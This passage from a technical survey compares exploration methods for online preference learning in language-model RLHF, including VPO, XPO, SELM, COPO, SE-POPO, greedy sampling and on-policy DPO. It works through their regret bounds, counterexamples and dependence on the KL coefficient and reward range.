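VPO can therefore train the policy directly by minimising the DPO loss plus αβ times the average of log π(y|x) over responses from π_cal. If π_cal is the reference policy, the added term is XPO's bonus up to a constant factor. The main remaining difference is that XPO draws one response of each pair from π_ref, while VPO draws both from the current policy.

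The guarantee for VPO covers rewards that are linear in d known features. If every reward the method considers lies between −C and C, regret is at most of order

exp(2C + C/β) · √(ρ · d · T)

apart from logarithms, where ρ is the largest ratio of π_cal to π_ref. The growth in T is the usual √T, but the factor in front is enormous when β is small. For C = 1 it is about 163,000 at β = 0.1 and 4 × 10²² at β = 0.02. The part that depends on β has a simple reading. Rewards between −C and C allow the current policy to give a response as little as exp(−2C/β) times its reference probability, so π_cal can produce a response up to ρ · exp(2C/β) times as often as the policy that collects the data. The square root of that ratio is √ρ · exp(C/β).

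Cen and colleagues also ran VPO on small artificial problems, one of them with ten responses and rewards between 0 and 1. With a well-chosen α, VPO had slightly higher total regret than a plain maximum-likelihood fit for the first 100 rounds and lower total regret afterwards. These tests used β = 1 or more, where exp(1/β) is at most 2.7, so they could not have shown whether regret grows exponentially with 1/β.

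Zhang, Yu and colleagues published a third method, Self-Exploring Language Models (SELM), in May 2024, the same month as VPO and XPO. Its bonus is the most reward any policy could gain over π_ref after subtracting the KL penalty. This is VPO's bonus with π_ref as the calibration policy, so SELM also lowers the log-probability of responses from π_ref.

### The bonus without calibration

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, examine what happens if a method uses J*(r) as its bonus without any such correction. They prove that under the usual KL penalty the bonus then has no effect on the policies that training can return. The reason is that DPO represents the reward as β log(π/π_ref), which already fixes the free constant in a particular way. With this reward, the best achievable value on a prompt is

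β log Σ π_ref(y|x) · π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) = β log 1 = 0

The value is zero for every policy, so the bonus cannot favour one over another.

With some other penalties, the uncorrected bonus is harmful. If the penalty is the forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), the bonus equals −β times that divergence. It is highest when π equals π_ref, so adding it pulls the policy back to the reference. Li and colleagues prove similar results for the Hellinger distance and a wider family of divergences.

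They conclude from this that existing bonuses often fail to achieve optimism, but that conclusion is too broad. As they acknowledge in their own appendix, the result about KL does not apply to the bonuses that XPO, SELM and VPO use in practice. SELM subtracts the average reward of π_ref, VPO has its calibration constraint, and XPO's bonus comes from a decomposition of regret that never involves J*(r). A narrower objection to VPO is valid, because its implementation uses the losing responses in the dataset as a stand-in for π_cal, and nothing ensures that their average reward is zero.

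Li and colleagues start their correction from a condition on derivatives: raising the probability of a response should increase the bonus more if π_ref gives that response less probability. To satisfy this condition, they replace the reward inside J* with one that also depends on π_ref, which offsets the penalty's effect. Under the KL penalty, their General Exploratory Bonus simplifies to the average, over responses from π_ref, of a function u that falls as π(y|x) rises. Choosing −log π(y|x), up to a constant, gives the bonus used by XPO and SELM, while −π(y|x) and 1/π(y|x) give new ones. If π(y|x) is the probability of the whole response, these choices behave very differently on long texts. At an average of 0.5 per token, a response of 100 tokens has probability 8 × 10⁻³¹, so −π(y|x) is practically constant and 1/π(y|x) is about 10³⁰.

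SELM's subtraction would also remove the pull towards π_ref under other penalties. The maximum in J* runs over all policies, including π_ref, which incurs no penalty, so J* minus π_ref's average reward is never negative, and it is zero only if π_ref is already optimal. Li and colleagues reject this approach because the expression simplifies to a single logarithm only under the KL penalty. Their objection is more about convenience than optimism, although the bonus after subtraction may fail their derivative condition for some responses.

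The framework has a regret bound, but in the October 2025 version the bound grows in proportion to T, and a method that never learns also has regret proportional to T. The proof therefore establishes which direction the bonus pushes, but not how fast a method that uses it would learn.

### Counting responses

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*, return to the older idea of a bonus that shrinks as a response appears more often in the data. None of the bonuses above depends directly on this count. Their theory assumes linear rewards and, like that of Pacchiano and colleagues, keeps a confidence set of feature weights. It scores each policy by the highest value that any weights in the set give it.

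The method, COPO, has regret of order d√T under this assumption, apart from logarithms and a constant. Unlike VPO's bound, this one does not depend exponentially on 1/β. It still grows exponentially with B, the limit on the size of the rewards, through a constant that Bai and colleagues write as 1/γ = 2 + e^B + e^(−B). The constant is about 5 for B = 1 and 150 for B = 5.

If every response has its own feature, the paper equates the bonus with the average of 1/√(N + λ), where N is the number of times a response has appeared and λ is a small constant. For a language model, a small network on top of the model's internal representation estimates N. Each time a response appears, the network trains to predict a fresh random label of +1 or −1. After N appearances, the average of the labels has a typical size of 1/√N, so the size of the network's prediction gives an approximate count.

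The count does not record which response each one was compared with. Comparing a response with itself raises its count by two but gives no information about its reward. The linear theory handles this better because it measures past data by the difference between the two responses' features, so an identical pair adds nothing.

### When both responses come from the current policy

Li and Yan use an example with no prompt and three responses to show how badly VPO's choice of response pairs can fail. Response a₀ has reward 1, and a₁ and a₂ have reward 0. The reference policy and the first policy choose uniformly among the three. The calibration policy gives a₀ more than half its probability and splits the rest equally between a₁ and a₂. The method considers all rewards between 0 and R_max.

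The first pair excludes a₀ with probability 4/9. The labels then depend only on the difference in reward between a₁ and a₂, so the reward of a₀ relative to them is unknown. VPO fills in this unknown optimistically. Its bonus measures improvement over π_cal, which mostly chooses a₀, so VPO sets the reward of a₀ to the lowest possible value, 0, and the higher of the other two to the highest, R_max. The next policy then gives a₀ a probability of at most 1/(2 + exp(R_max/β)), so the next pair will almost certainly exclude a₀ too. The relative reward of a₀ is then still unknown, and VPO makes the same choice in the following round.

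Li and Yan prove that, if R_max/β is at least 3, then for every positive α, VPO has at least a 4/(9e) probability, or about 16%, of staying at least ½ short of the optimum for exp(R_max/β)/2 rounds. With R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, the failure can last about 11,000 rounds. If the learner had kept sampling pairs from the reference policy, five in nine would have included the best response.

The same failure can occur without the unusual choice of a calibration policy that already favours the best response. Suppose π_cal is also uniform, the first pair consists of a₁ and a₂, and a₁ wins. A reward of R_max for a₁ and 0 for the other two responses now maximises both the likelihood and the bonus. With R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, the next policy gives a₁ a probability of 0.9999. Nearly every later pair then consists of two copies of a₁, and it takes about 5,500 rounds on average for any other response to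 appear.

The underlying problem is that the uncertainty driving the bonus differs from the uncertainty that the next label reduces. The bonus depends on rewards relative to π_cal, while a label comparing two responses from the current policy only gives information about the difference between their rewards.

### When one response always comes from the reference policy

One fix is to draw the second response from the calibration policy, so that each label measures the difference that the bonus concerns. Li and Yan point out that XPO and SELM do this, with π_ref as the calibration policy. Their second example shows that this fix can also fail, because comparisons with a much worse response provide very little information.

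A label is most informative when the two responses are of similar quality, because the sigmoid is steep around zero and almost flat far from it. Suppose two responses have rewards of 10 and 8. Against a response of reward 0, the first wins with probability 0.99995 and the second with probability 0.99966. We would need about 9,000 comparisons to have a 95% chance of seeing the second one lose even once. If we compare the two directly, the better response wins 88% of the time, and the majority of three labels picks it 96% of the time.

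Li and Yan build their example on this fact. Response a₀ has reward 0, a₁ has reward R_max, and a₂ has reward R_max − 2. The reference policy gives a₁ and a₂ a probability of 1/κ each and a₀ the rest, where κ is at least 4. As long as the comparison response is always a₀ and the new response always wins, the objective reaches its maximum when a₁ and a₂ both have the highest allowed reward. The policy then gives them equal probability, although the optimal policy would almost never choose a₂ when β is small.

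Take R_max = 10, κ = 1,000 and β = 0.1. Choosing a₂ half the time leaves the policy about 0.93 short of the optimum. To find out which response is better, the learner can wait for the reference policy to produce a₁ or a₂. This happens once in 500 rounds on average, and half of those pairs will be two copies of the same response. The learner can also wait for one of the good responses to lose to a₀, which takes thousands of rounds. Because there are two ways to learn, the lower bound takes the smaller of two numbers. The theorem shows that if β is at most 1 and κ is at most exp(R_max/β), the method can stay at least 0.01 short of the optimum for min(κ, exp(R_max)/2) rounds, with probability at least 1/64.

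The number κ has a more general definition. Li and Yan assume that there are constants κ and τ, both at least 1, with the following property:

if exp(r(a₊) − r(a₋)) ≥ τ, then π_ref(a₊)/π_ref(a₋) ≥ 1/κ

Whenever one response is clearly better than another, the reference policy gives the better one at least 1/κ of the other's probability. A large κ means that the reference policy gives some response a much higher probability than one that people consider much better. If good responses are only 50 times rarer than bad ones, κ is about 50 and the example wastes at most about 50 rounds. The result is a concern for reference policies that rarely produce good responses, which is the situation XPO was designed for.

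The example has only three responses, so coverability is at most 3, and a hard policy class cannot explain the slow learning. Some of the exponential dependence on R_max in XPO's guarantee therefore comes from comparing with a fixed, poor reference policy, and a better proof could not remove it.

### Comparing successive policies

Li and Yan propose to let the calibration policy improve along with the learner. Round t of their algorithm has three steps.

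1. Draw one response from the previous policy π_{t−1} and one from the current policy π_t, and obtain a label.
2. Fit a reward function to all the labels, with a bonus for the largest improvement over π_t that the reward function would allow.
3. Take the optimal policy for this reward function as π_{t+1}.

The policy π_{t+1} is optimistic relative to π_t, and the next round compares these two, so each label tests the assumption that led the learner to change its policy. In the proof, the regret of a round splits into a term for how well the reward function fits the labels and a term for the error in the predicted difference between π_t and π_{t−1}. The label from that round measures this error directly.

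This approach solves the problem in both examples. In the first, a learner stuck on a₁ receives a bonus for assuming that another response beats a₁, so it soon tries a₀ and compares the two. In the second, once successive policies both favour a₁ and a₂, about half of the pairs contain both responses.

For a fixed list of A responses and no prompts, the regret is at most of order

(τ + κ^β · T^((β+1)/(β+2))) × a polynomial in A, R_max and log T

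The exponent of T is ½ when β = 0, about 0.52 when β = 0.1, and ⅔ when β = 1. With 100 times as many rounds, the average shortfall per round drops by a factor of 10 at β = 0, about 9 at β = 0.1 and 4.6 at β = 1. A poorly matched reference policy has little effect when β is small. At β = 0.1, for example, κ = 1,000,000 contributes a factor of only 4. Li and Yan conjecture that any method without exponential factors must have a slower rate than √T, but they leave open whether theirs is the best possible.

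The restriction to bandits without prompts is severe. The algorithm learns a reward for each response separately, without generalizing between them, and the simplified form of the bound contains A³, where A is the number of responses. A language model can produce so many responses that a bound polynomial in A is useless without further structure. The result is valuable for its sampling rule, which other methods could adopt.

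### SE-POPO: improving the opponent in stages

Chen and colleagues reached a similar diagnosis earlier in 2025, and their method does allow prompts and shared features. They have in mind questions with one correct answer, where judges prefer the right response almost every time. A win rate of 99.9% corresponds to a reward difference of 6.9. With R_max at 6.9, the exponential factor in XPO's sample complexity, exp(4R_max), is about a trillion.

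Their method, SE-POPO, changes both the bonus and the source of comparison responses. The new bonus is the predicted win rate of a policy's responses against those of a fixed policy, the sampler π_sam. Because a win rate cannot exceed 1, extreme rewards add little to this bonus. Raising a response's predicted advantage from 5 to 10 would add 5 to a bonus based on reward, but less than 0.007 to the predicted win rate.

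SE-POPO runs in about R_max stages of T rounds each.

1. In the first stage, the sampler is the reference policy.
2. In each round, the learner draws one response from its current policy and one from the sampler, obtains a label, and minimises the DPO loss minus α times the predicted win rate against the sampler.
3. At the end of the stage, a random choice among the policies from that stage becomes the sampler for the next one.
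4. The policy that comes out of the last stage is the result.

Within one stage, Chen and colleagues measure regret by how much more often the best policy would beat the sampler than the learner's policies do. They prove that this gap in win rate, averaged over the stage, is at most on the order of √(d/T), up to logarithmic factors, plus a term proportional to β. The bound contains no R_max because they never convert win rates into rewards in the proof.

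That conversion has to happen eventually, and it is safe only if the sampler is good enough. Let y* be the best response to a prompt, y the learner's response and y′ the sampler's. The preference-to-reward lemma states that, if y is better than y′ by at most 1, then

r(y*) − r(y) ≤ 20 · R_max · [ P(y* beats y′) − P(y beats y′) ]

The proof has three cases. Since the reward of y is at most 1 higher than that of y′, y beats y′ at most 73% of the time. If y* beats y′ more than 80% of the time, the two win rates differ by at least 0.05, and multiplying by 20 · R_max gives at least R_max, which no reward difference can exceed. The same argument works if y beats y′ less than 45% of the time, because y* always beats y′ at least half the time. In the remaining case, both win rates fall on the steep part of the sigmoid, where the slope is well above 1/20, so the difference in reward is at most 20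 times the difference in win rate.

The stages are needed because a bad sampler violates the lemma's condition. Suppose that the best response has reward 10, the first sampler's responses have reward 0, and each stage gets the learner's win rate to within 0.05 of the best possible. In the first stage, a response with reward 2.9 is good enough, because it wins 95% of the time. That response becomes the opponent in the second stage, where the learner needs a reward of 5.9 to get within 0.05 again. The third stage reaches 8.5 and the fourth 9.7. To get from 0 to 9.7 in a single stage, the learner would have to measure win rates to within about 0.000016.

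The final error is of order R_max³ · √(d/T), leaving out logarithms and the size of the reward class. The lemma contributes one factor of R_max, and the errors that accumulate over the stages contribute another. The third covers the cases in which the last sampler is still bad, each of which can cost up to R_max in reward. An error of ε thus takes about d · R_max⁶/ε² rounds per stage, and with R_max stages the total is of order

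d · R_max⁷ · log|R| / ε²

where |R| is the number of reward functions in the class, which must contain the true one. At a reward range of 6.9, R_max⁷ is about 750,000.

The dimension d comes from the assumption that the probability that y beats y′ is a linear function of d known features of the prompt and the two responses. The Bradley-Terry model, which SE-POPO also assumes, makes this probability a sigmoid of the difference between the two responses' rewards, and few natural sets of features satisfy both assumptions. Giving every combination of prompt and responses its own feature would satisfy the linear assumption, but d would then equal the number of combinations. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues replace d with a version of the eluder coefficient, a general complexity measure much like the one used in XPO's broader theorem.

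The guarantee is for reward without the KL penalty, and it requires β to shrink faster than 1/√T. It also does not cover the responses produced during training. In the early stages the learner only needs a high win rate against a weak opponent, so its responses can remain far below the best for a fixed share of the rounds. Li and Yan, by contrast, bound the total regret at a fixed β.

Unlike the theory, the experiments keep β at 0.1, drop the part of the bonus that would require fresh samples at every gradient step, and draw both responses from the latest policy instead of using a fixed sampler. Chen and colleagues prove that dropping this part of the bonus changes the win-rate bound only by a term proportional to β, but their theorem does not cover the change of sampler.

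They also tested the choice of comparison response separately, using iterative DPO without a bonus. After three iterations, a model trained on pairs from the latest policy beat the starting model 91.2% of the time, compared with 89.4% for a model whose second responses came from the reference policy. The difference is small but in the direction the theory predicts. The average rewards are harder to use because the published table lists the higher final reward for pairing with the reference policy, which contradicts the text. The two entries were probably swapped, since the paper's main results list the higher value for ordinary iterative DPO.

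### What each guarantee costs

The table shows how the number of comparisons needed for an average error of ε depends on the main quantities, ignoring logarithms. For VPO and COPO, it uses the smallest reward range consistent with the limit on the size of rewards, so the true number can be higher.

| Method | Second response comes from | Growth with ε | Cost of a small β | Cost of a large R_max | Where the proof applies |
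|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPO | reference policy | 1/ε² | no exponential factor | exp(4R_max) | general policy classes with low coverability |
| VPO | current policy | 1/ε² | exp(R_max/β) or more | exp(2R_max) or more, on top of the cost of β | rewards linear in known features |
| COPO | not fixed by the theorem | 1/ε² | no exponential factor | exp(R_max) or more | rewards linear in known features |
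| Li and Yan's method | previous policy | 1/ε^(2+β) | none; a small β helps | polynomial | a finite list of responses, no prompts |
| SE-POPO | sampler, updated in stages | 1/ε² | β must shrink faster than 1/√T | R_max⁷ | preferences linear in known features, with an extension to general classes |

VPO's entry for β agrees with the lower bound, since VPO fails for exp(R_max/β)/2 rounds in the first example. XPO's guarantee contains exp(4R_max), but its failure in the second example lasts for only exp(R_max)/2 rounds, so its actual dependence on R_max may be much weaker than the theorem allows. The two methods with only polynomial dependence on R_max both replace the fixed reference policy with an opponent that improves during training. Neither proof separates the effect of the bonus from that of the better opponent, which could also be used without a bonus.

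## The case for online sampling without a bonus

There are two mathematical arguments against exploration bonuses. The first is that the KL penalty keeps policies random and limits the harm from small errors in the estimated reward, so a learner can act on its current best estimate and still collect the data that will correct it. The second is that comparing a policy's own responses becomes more informative as the policy improves. Researchers have turned both arguments into proofs, but each proof contains a quantity that can grow exponentially as β shrinks, so the proofs don't contradict the lower bound for online DPO.

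### Why small errors cost little

Suppose a learner has an estimate r̂ of the reward and uses the policy π̂ that would be optimal if r̂ were correct. Its shortfall is β times the KL divergence of π̂ from π*. The closed form of the optimal policy shows that log(π̂/π*) equals (r̂ − r)/β, up to a constant for each prompt. For two distributions that are close together, the KL divergence is about half the variance of this logarithm, so

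J(π*) − J(π̂) ≈ Var(r̂ − r) / (2β)

where the variance is over responses to the same prompt. Take two responses that are equally common under π_ref, with β = 1 and a true reward difference of 0.5. If the learner's estimate of the difference is 0.4, its policy falls short by about 0.0012. An estimate of 0.45 reduces the shortfall to 0.0003. Halving the error cuts the loss to a quarter.

Without a penalty, the best policy always chooses the response with the highest reward, and a learner that picks the wrong one loses the whole difference in reward. In the hardest problems this difference is about as large as the estimation error, so the loss is proportional to the error. Estimation errors typically shrink like 1/√t after t rounds, so the total loss over T rounds grows like 1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + …, which is about 2√T. Squared errors shrink like 1/t, and their sum is close to log T. After 10,000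 rounds the two sums are about 200 and 10.

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first proof of logarithmic regret for online learning under a KL penalty that needs no coverage assumption. Their bound is of order

(1/β) · d · log(N·T)

where N is the number of reward functions in the class and d is its eluder dimension, which here measures how often new data can surprise the learner. Earlier analyses discarded the penalty terms at an early step and were left with a sum of unsquared errors, which gives √T.

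This result alone does not support sampling without a bonus, because Zhao and colleagues use an optimistic algorithm, KL-UCB, which adds a bonus to the estimated reward of each uncertain response. KL-UCB also learns from numerical rewards, although they expect the proof to carry over to comparisons. The exact version of the formula above averages the squared error over a policy between π̂ and π*, and the learner has no data from that policy. The proof uses the bonus to keep the estimated reward from falling below the true one. The average is then largest for the policy that the learner uses, so its own data are enough. A method without a bonus has to make up for the missing data in another way.

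### When the logarithm takes over

In *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026) derive nearly exact rates for the simplest case: K responses, no prompts, and noisy numerical rewards with averages between 0 and 1. KL-UCB has regret of order (K/β)·log²T if T is at least K/β², and of order √(KT) otherwise, up to logarithms. They also prove lower bounds for every algorithm, of order (K/β)·log(β²T/K) and √(KT) in the same two regimes, so no method can do much better than KL-UCB, with or without a bonus.

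The penalty hardly speeds up learning until the number of rounds, T, reaches the threshold K/β². If T rounds are spread evenly over K responses, each estimated reward is off by about √(K/T). The quadratic formula is accurate only when these errors are smaller than β, because an error of β already changes the odds between two responses by a factor of e. The errors fall to about β when T = K/β². With 1,000 responses, this takes 100,000 rounds at β = 0.1 and 2.5 million at β = 0.02.

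Ji and colleagues ran simulations with four responses and a million rounds. Without a penalty, they found the expected √T growth. With a penalty, the growth slowed over time, and more so when β was larger. Under the formula, the threshold is 1,600 rounds for β = 0.05 and a million for β = 0.002, two of the values they tried.

They also point out that low regret in regularised reward does not imply low regret in ordinary reward. In the example with a reward difference of 0.5 and β = 1, the optimal policy for regularised reward chooses the worse response 38% of the time. It loses an average of 0.19 in ordinary reward per round, but this loss does not count as regret in regularised reward.

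### Greedy sampling

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) removes the bonus. Its proof starts from a limit on how far an optimal policy can move from π_ref. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, then exp(r/β) lies between 1 and exp(1/β), and so does its average Z(x). For any such reward function, the ratio of the optimal policy to π_ref is therefore between exp(−1/β) and exp(1/β) for every response. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) states the consequence for coverage, which is that the density ratio of π* to π_ref never exceeds exp(1/β).

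A learner that always uses the optimal policy for its current estimate therefore gives a nonzero probability to every response that π_ref can produce. At β = 1, each response keeps at least 37% of its reference probability, but at β = 0.1 the guaranteed minimum is only 1/22,000 of it.

The algorithm is XPO with its optimism coefficient α set to zero, except that the learner fits a reward function by maximum likelihood and then switches to the optimal policy for it. Comparing the two algorithms' guarantees shows how much the bonus helps in theory.

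For the Bradley-Terry model, Wu and colleagues state a regret of order exp(1/β)·d·log(N·T). The full factor, given in their appendix, is (1/β)·exp(2/β). The proof shifts the estimated reward by a constant for each prompt, so that the estimate and the true reward have the same average over responses from π_ref. This shift does not affect the policy. The shortfall is then at most 1/β times the average squared error in the predicted reward difference between a response and one from π_ref. The labels measure this difference because every comparison response comes from π_ref.

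That average is still over the intermediate policy, from which the learner has no data. But the intermediate policy and the current one are each within a factor of exp(1/β) of π_ref, so any response's probability under one is at most exp(2/β) times its probability under the other. Replacing the intermediate policy with the current one therefore multiplies the bound by exp(2/β), and the eluder dimension limits the sum of squared errors on the learner's own data to order d·log(N·T). With an optimistic estimate, as in KL-UCB, the replacement doesn't add this factor.

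Wu and colleagues also cover general preferences, for which no hidden reward needs to exist and cycles are possible. They treat the problem as a game between two policies, each of which pays a KL penalty for moving away from π_ref. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no opponent can beat once both penalties count. It satisfies

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(P(y beats π)/β) / Z(x)

where P(y beats π) is the probability that y beats a response drawn from π. Since probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the same limits on the ratio to π_ref apply. In each round the learner fits a preference function and uses its equilibrium policy. Regret measures how far this policy falls below an even result against its strongest opponent.

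The strongest opponent depends on the true preferences, which the learner does not know. Wu and colleagues use the errors in the estimated preferences to bound the distance between this opponent and the learner's policy. This gave the first logarithmic regret bound for general preferences, but its leading factor is of order exp(9/β)/β³. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* later reduced the factor to (1/β)·exp(1/β) by bounding the KL divergence between the two policies more directly.

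Wu and colleagues compared greedy sampling with optimistic methods in simulations with six possible responses and rewards or preferences based on five features. Regret grew at a similar rate for all methods, but greedy sampling ended with slightly more, which they attribute to its larger constant. These comparisons provide little evidence about small β because they used β = 1, where no response can become much rarer than it is under π_ref. Separate runs of greedy sampling alone went down to β = 1/3.

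### Greedy and optimistic sampling as β shrinks

*When Greedy Sampling Explores* also removes the eluder dimension from the bound. The intermediate policy gives each response at most exp(2/β) times the probability that any earlier policy gave it. The data from every past round are therefore relevant to the current estimate, and the average squared error after t rounds is at most of order exp(2/β)·log(N·T)/t. Summing over rounds gives a regret of order

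(1/β) · exp(2/β) · log T · log(N·T)

for numerical rewards and for Bradley-Terry comparisons alike. This is useful for rich classes of reward functions, whose eluder dimension can be very large.

The paper's optimistic methods for comparisons have a regret bound of order d/β, ignoring logarithms, where d is the eluder dimension. This bound has no factor exponential in 1/β, so greedy sampling has the better bound only when exp(2/β)·log T is smaller than d. For T = 10,000, this requires an eluder dimension above about 70 at β = 1, 500 at β = 0.5 and 4.5 billion at β = 0.1. An optimistic method also has a regret bound of order √(d·T) for every β, which limits how much its guarantee can worsen as the penalty weakens.

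These comparisons are between upper bounds, and actual regret may follow a different pattern. The paper tests this on a small problem with numerical rewards, three prompts, three responses and five candidate reward functions. Over 5,000 rounds, greedy sampling had substantially lower regret than the optimistic method for large and moderate values of β. As β fell towards 0.0005, the optimistic method came to have lower regret, because the greedy policy became concentrated and could stay on inferior responses. The bonus also adds regret, since it makes the learner keep trying uncertain responses that turn out to be poor.

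### Penalties other than KL

Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) prove in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* that the quadratic effect holds for every strongly convex penalty, not only the KL divergence. Such a penalty curves upwards at least as fast as some quadratic function. Examples include the chi-squared divergence, which can limit over-optimisation of an imperfect reward, and Tsallis entropy, which can encourage policies that use only a few responses.

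The analysis assumes general preferences in which the chance that y beats y′ depends on φ(y)ᵀΘφ(y′), where φ is a list of d known features and Θ is an unknown matrix. Swapping the responses reverses the sign of this expression, and the model allows cycles. Let X be how far the learner's policy falls short against its strongest opponent, D the distance between those two policies, and E the error in the estimate of Θ. Errors cancel when a policy plays against itself, so X is at most of order E·D, plus a term in E². Strong convexity implies D² is at most of order X/β. Combining these bounds gives X ≤ E·√(X/β), so X ≤ E²/β, up to constants.

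Greedy sampling then has regret of order d⁴·log²T/(β·C_min), where C_min depends on how well the available responses cover the feature space. This bound has no factor of exp(1/β), which the proof for the KL penalty uses to guarantee that the learner keeps sampling every response. Lee and colleagues instead assume the coverage they need.

### Data that improve with the policy

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) give the other main argument against a bonus in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. They follow the coverage of the current policy and show how it can improve during training, whereas most theory treats the coverage of π_ref as a fixed number that determines how hard the problem is.

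Their policies have the form

π_θ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(θ·φ(x,y))

where φ is a list of d known features and θ a list of d weights with length at most R. The optimal policy has weights θ*. R therefore limits how far training can move the policy from π_ref on a logarithmic scale. Kim and colleagues assume in their main comparison that β is about 1/R, which means that the rewards have a range of order 1.

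Coverage here is measured by C(r), the largest possible ratio of the variance of any combination of features under π* to its variance under a policy within distance r of θ*. C alone means C(R), the value at the start of training, which is at most exp(2R) and may be much smaller.

In each round of on-policy DPO, the learner draws n pairs with both responses from the current policy, obtains labels, and fits a new policy to this batch alone. The DPO loss keeps π_ref as its reference throughout. If the current weights are within r of θ*, the squared distance of the new weights is at most of order

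R² · C(r) / n

apart from constants, logarithms and factors that depend on the features. A batch that is large enough brings the policy closer to θ*. C(r) is smaller there, so the next batch of the same size gives a more accurate fit.

Suppose that R = 5 and that C(r) grows exponentially from 1 at r = 0 to 1,000 at r = 5. Starting from a distance of 5, the formula gives 3.5, 1.3, 0.27, 0.13 and 0.12 after five successive batches of 2,000 pairs. Coverage is nearly perfect after the third batch, and from then on only the batch size limits the accuracy. If all 10,000 pairs came from π_ref, the formula would give a distance of 1.6. With batches of fewer than 1,000 pairs, the bound after the first round is no better than the starting distance of 5, so the argument cannot show any improvement.

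Offline learning cannot benefit from this effect. Kim and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that learns only from pairs drawn from π_ref needs at least on the order of C/ε² comparisons to bring the weights within ε of θ*. Their proof uses a skewed reference policy and a set of possible optimal policies that are close to uniform. Telling these policies apart requires comparisons with responses π_ref rarely gives, so most of the data carry almost no information. If the offline data come from another model, that model's coverage replaces C in the bound.

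On-policy DPO needs on the order of R²/ε² or C·ln(R/ε) comparisons, whichever is larger. For C = 1,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, with constants and further logarithms dropped, the two requirements are

- offline: 1,000/0.01 = 100,000
- on-policy: the larger of 25/0.01 = 2,500 and 1,000 × ln 50 ≈ 3,900, so 3,900.

The on-policy figure is slightly too favorable. If every batch contains the 2,500 pairs that the final accuracy requires, about four rounds take nearly 10,000 pairs. Kim and colleagues show that unequal batches can require fewer pairs if C(r) grows fast enough with r. A large first batch deals with the poor initial coverage, smaller ones follow, and a large final batch provides the accuracy. The total is then on the order of C + R²/ε², or 3,500 pairs here.

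The resulting policy is better than the distance ε suggests, because its KL divergence from π* is at most of order ε². With β = 0.2, a distance of 0.1 therefore corresponds to a shortfall of about 0.002 in regularised reward. Offline and on-policy learning both have the fast rate that the KL penalty makes possible when error is measured by this shortfall. Fresh data remove the factor C from the part of the number of samples needed that grows with the desired accuracy.

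The theorem's constants are much less encouraging than the example. The required batch size is inversely proportional to λ, the smallest variance of any feature combination under π*. With ten features, βR = 1 and the most favourable possible λ, the minimum batch is about 280,000 times C, or 280 million pairs for C = 1,000. The comparison between offline and on-policy learning is therefore more reliable for describing growth rates than for predicting the results of a particular training run.

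The same mechanism works when the learner receives differences in reward from a reward model instead of wins and losses. Kim and colleagues prove that the error from a limited batch then shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n, until the reward model's own error dominates.

They also warn against using the previous round's policy as the new reference policy, as REBEL does. Each round then multiplies the probabilities by another factor of exp(r/β), so K rounds produce the optimal policy for a KL coefficient of β/K. Five rounds at β = 0.5 produce the optimal policy for β = 0.1, and the limit on the density ratio rises from 7 to 22,000. A learner that relies on the KL penalty to keep its policy random would gradually lose that randomness.

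### Two rounds with an optimal design

Kim and colleagues also describe a method that needs an amount of data that does not depend on C. It uses optimal experimental design, the branch of statistics concerned with choosing measurements before seeing any results. A G-optimal design is the distribution over measurements that minimizes the largest uncertainty about any prediction. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that with d features and n measurements, the variance of the most uncertain prediction can be as low as d/n times the variance of a single measurement. If each of d responses has its own feature, for example, the design measures all of them equally often, however rare some are under π_ref.

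Comparisons reveal only differences, so the method measures each response's features relative to an average for the same prompt. It then proceeds as follows.

1. For each prompt, compute the best design over responses. Then compute a design over prompts, using the centred features.
2. Collect n pairs, half of them from π_ref and half from the design, and fit a policy with the DPO loss.
3. Collect another n pairs, half from the new policy and half from the design, and fit the final policy.

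The design makes the first fit accurate enough in every direction that the new policy covers π* well, so the second batch is informative about the responses π* is likely to produce. Kim and colleagues prove that n of order d·R²/ε² is sufficient, with the error weighted by how much the features vary under π*. The responses from the design can be ready before training begins. They say that the earlier method of Xiong and colleagues needs a number of rounds proportional to d and has to recompute its exploration policy after each round.

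The method has no bonus, but it still explores deliberately, because it draws half of its responses from a distribution chosen for its information value. Its result therefore supports the view that the policy's own randomness is not enough to avoid the dependence on C. The method would also be hard to apply to a language model, because the features have to be known in advance and the learner has to compute a separate design over all possible responses for every prompt.

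### Reconciling the guarantees with the lower bound

Xie and colleagues' counterexample, in which online DPO can stay at π_ref for ½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds, also applies to greedy sampling, because drawing the comparison response from the current policy is the same as drawing it from π_ref as long as the current policy is π_ref. Wu and colleagues left open whether their exponential factor was necessary. The counterexample implies that some exponential dependence on 1/β is unavoidable in the worst case, though the exponent could be much smaller than the 2/β in their proof.

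Regret can be logarithmic despite such a delay because the logarithmic rate describes growth in T for a fixed β. The delay does not depend on T, so a large enough constant in front of log T can account for it. The next table shows how large the constants are for rewards between 0 and 1. The rows for greedy and optimistic sampling give the number of comparisons after which the regret bound guarantees an average shortfall of 0.01, leaving out numerical constants. Both rows assume 1,000 candidate reward functions, and the optimistic row also assumes an eluder dimension of 100.

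| | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit on the shortfall of π_ref | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 1 | 1 |
| Greedy sampling | 170,000 | 3.6 million | 7 billion | 7 × 10¹⁴ | 2 × 10⁵¹ |
| Optimistic sampling | 190,000 | 400,000 | 1 million | 2.1 million | 12 million |
| Largest possible C, taking R = 1/β | 7 | 55 | 22,000 | 490 million | 3 × 10⁴³ |
| Rounds for which online DPO can stay stuck | no result | no result | no result | no result | 260 |

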